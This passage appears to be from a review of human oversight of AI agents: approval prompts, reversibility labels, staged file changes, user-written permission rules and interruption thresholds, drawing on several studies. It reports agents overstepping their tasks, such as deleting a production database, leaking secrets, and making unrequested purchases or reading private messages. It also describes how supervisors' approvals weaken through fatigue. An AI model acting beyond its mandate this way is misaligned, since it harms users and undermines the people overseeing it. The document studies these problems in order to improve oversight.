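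A wrong label could do harm, because people may approve an action too quickly if the prompt says it "can be undone" when it can't. Recoverable damage can also look permanent. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's website made the backups look unavailable, but the company was able to recover the database. Of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could judge recovery, 31% described damage that was easy to reverse, 29% damage that took substantial effort to reverse, and 40% damage that was partly or wholly permanent. A yes-or-no label would hide the middle group. A label such as "Restorable from last night's backup, losing today's bookings" would be more accurate.

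Zhong and colleagues built a file system that makes more actions reversible. It stores an agent's changes separately and leaves the original files as they were until the user accepts the changes. The agent can inspect the result of each command and go back to an earlier state. The user reviews the combined changes at the end, instead of guessing the effect of each command beforehand.

In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so the agents left them, but the system still held them for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without the system, and needed fewer interactions with the user.

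With staging, a person reviews what happened once instead of making many predictions, and this should be easier. But they could face a very long list of changes at the end of the day, when they are tired. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found it difficult to review large changes or changes across many files.

Some effects also can't be staged or undone, such as an agent reading a password and sending it somewhere. Leaked secrets accounted for 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified. Their system therefore still requires approval before an agent reads sensitive files, and the prompt shows which file is involved and whether the agent is trying to read or change it. The system covers only the file system, so it could not have held back a command to a remote database such as the one at PocketOS.

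### Do rules written in advance work better?

A supervisor could also answer the prompts beforehand by writing rules, such as "never delete anything" or "ask before spending money". Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven actions were necessary for the scripted tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

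One group had to approve every action. For a second group, a language model had selected in advance ten actions that needed a prompt, including all seven unrequested ones. People in the third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Asked about every action | Model chose when to ask | Own rules |
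|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection, about 20 percentage points below the first group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference from the second group was less certain and was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not offset this weaker protection by helping people complete more of the necessary actions, because the other groups already completed 94% and 97%.

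The rules failed mainly because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions to be made later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had personally approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

"Ask" is a less cautious choice than it looks, because it postpones the decision until the person is busy. Before the simulated day, people had also said how the assistant should handle some examples. In 56 cases, a person was later prompted about an action they had said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those they approved it.

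It is harder to explain why people with rules approved more of what they saw, but they may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases. Leaving out people whose "never" rule had blocked the action may have raised the 67% figure, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the share of unrequested actions blocked counts everyone and was still lowest in this group. Yan added people to the rules group after the original random assignment, though the result was similar without them.

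In this experiment, the second group saw fewer prompts and spent longer on each one, about 12 seconds compared with 8 in the first group, but blocked no more of the unrequested actions. Some of the extra time may be because the model had removed most of the easy prompts. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause fatigue, since Anthropic's testers performed worst after 50.

The second group's prompts also lacked a potentially useful explanation. The model had singled out every unrequested action, but the prompts described these actions in the same way as in the other groups, without adding "you did not ask for this". That sentence would give people a reason to check the action more carefully, and a future experiment could easily test it.

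Rules might save more time over a longer period. Writing them took about 31 seconds, and answering the remaining prompts took about 98, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved everything. On a second, similar day the rules would already be written, so they would save about 44 seconds, which is a small gain if they also let more unwanted actions through.

Yan suggests that a system could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one person. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may only show that someone was tired or in a hurry. The two positions are compatible if the system asks the user to confirm the rule, but a tired person might click through that prompt too.

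### When should an agent interrupt?

Most of the prompts discussed so far appear because a command is of a certain type. Developers tend to step in for other reasons. Wu and colleagues asked what led them to intervene:

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
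| It changed more than requested | 51% |
| It was about to change files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

Misunderstandings may top the list of developers' worries only because they are more common than dangerous commands. Still, a prompt that only requests permission to run a command leaves out their most common worry, which is whether the agent is still doing the right task. A line such as "this file is outside the project you asked me to change" would address it.

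Developers also wanted agents to pause where they had seen agents go wrong. Of those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. Overall, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical or live systems, and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous.

When the prompt appears during the task also matters. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result. Confirming a step can catch an early mistake before later work depends on it, which can avoid a restart. However, this finding is about preferences, and in the driving experiments preferences were a poor guide to performance.

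A simple rule is to interrupt when the expected saving is greater than the cost of the interruption:

chance of a mistake × chance the person catches it × cost of the mistake > cost of interrupting

Suppose an interruption takes one minute of work and a mistake takes 30 minutes to fix. If the person always catches mistakes, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 3.3%. If the person catches only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, asking is worthwhile only when the chance is above about 25%. A prompt that helps the person catch more mistakes therefore justifies more interruptions.

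The harm a mistake would do matters just as much. If a mistake would cause a 30-hour outage, even a person who catches only 13.6% of mistakes should see a prompt when the chance of a mistake is above 0.4%. If an undo button cuts the time lost to ten minutes, prompting that person is worthwhile only when a mistake is more likely than not. Agents should save prompts for actions that are hard to reverse and handle the rest with staging or undo.

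No setting will suit everyone, because people disagree about when to step in. In Yan's experiment, 88% of the people who had to approve every action let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only about a third let it buy travel insurance or read private messages unasked. Based on the approval rates for all seven unrequested actions, two people picked at random would make the same decision about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if each tossed a coin.

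Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since one person may be glad of $12 travel insurance and another may not want it. But the disagreement makes it harder to train an agent to ask at the right moment, because a question that one person finds useful at that moment may annoy another. Developers also differ consistently in how much they let agents do. When Wu and colleagues asked developers about 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between kinds of work explained 2%.

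### What carries over from cars and hospitals

Researchers have tested a few of the findings about alarms with software agents. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer commands as a session went on, much as nurses responded more slowly after hearing many needless alarms. The testers' results are stronger evidence in one respect, because they faced more than a thousand dangerous commands, while very few of the nurses' alarms needed action. Hospitals have found it hard to show that removing needless alarms makes staff respond better, and Yan's experiment had a similar result.

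The case for showing a command's effects rests partly on an analogy with laboratory studies of alarms, in which people ignored fewer alarms when they could check the data behind them. For software agents, the only evidence is that developers who inspect diffs report approving changes more carefully. None of these studies compared how many dangerous commands people stopped when randomly assigned to see either the raw command or its effect.

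Applying the distinction between status and command displays to approval prompts is also an analogy. "This will delete the live database" resembles a status display, and "Recommended: deny" resembles a command display. The icing experiment suggests that a wrong recommendation would do more harm than a wrong description, but the pilots could feel the aircraft shake, whereas someone supervising a software agent may have no independent sign that the description is wrong. One of Salerno's interviewees said that when an agent delegates work to other agents, it is impossible to perceive what they are doing.

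The seven-second time budget carries over least well, because an agent waiting for approval can usually wait longer. Its prompt doesn't need to be cut to six words to meet a deadline. A better reason to keep it short is that the supervisor may have another hundred prompts to read.

One of Yan's proposals would change this by letting a reversible action go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels it. Silence would then count as approval, and the supervisor would again have only seconds to understand what was about to happen. That may be acceptable for archiving an email, which the user can restore, but the agent should wait for an answer before deleting a database that has no backup.
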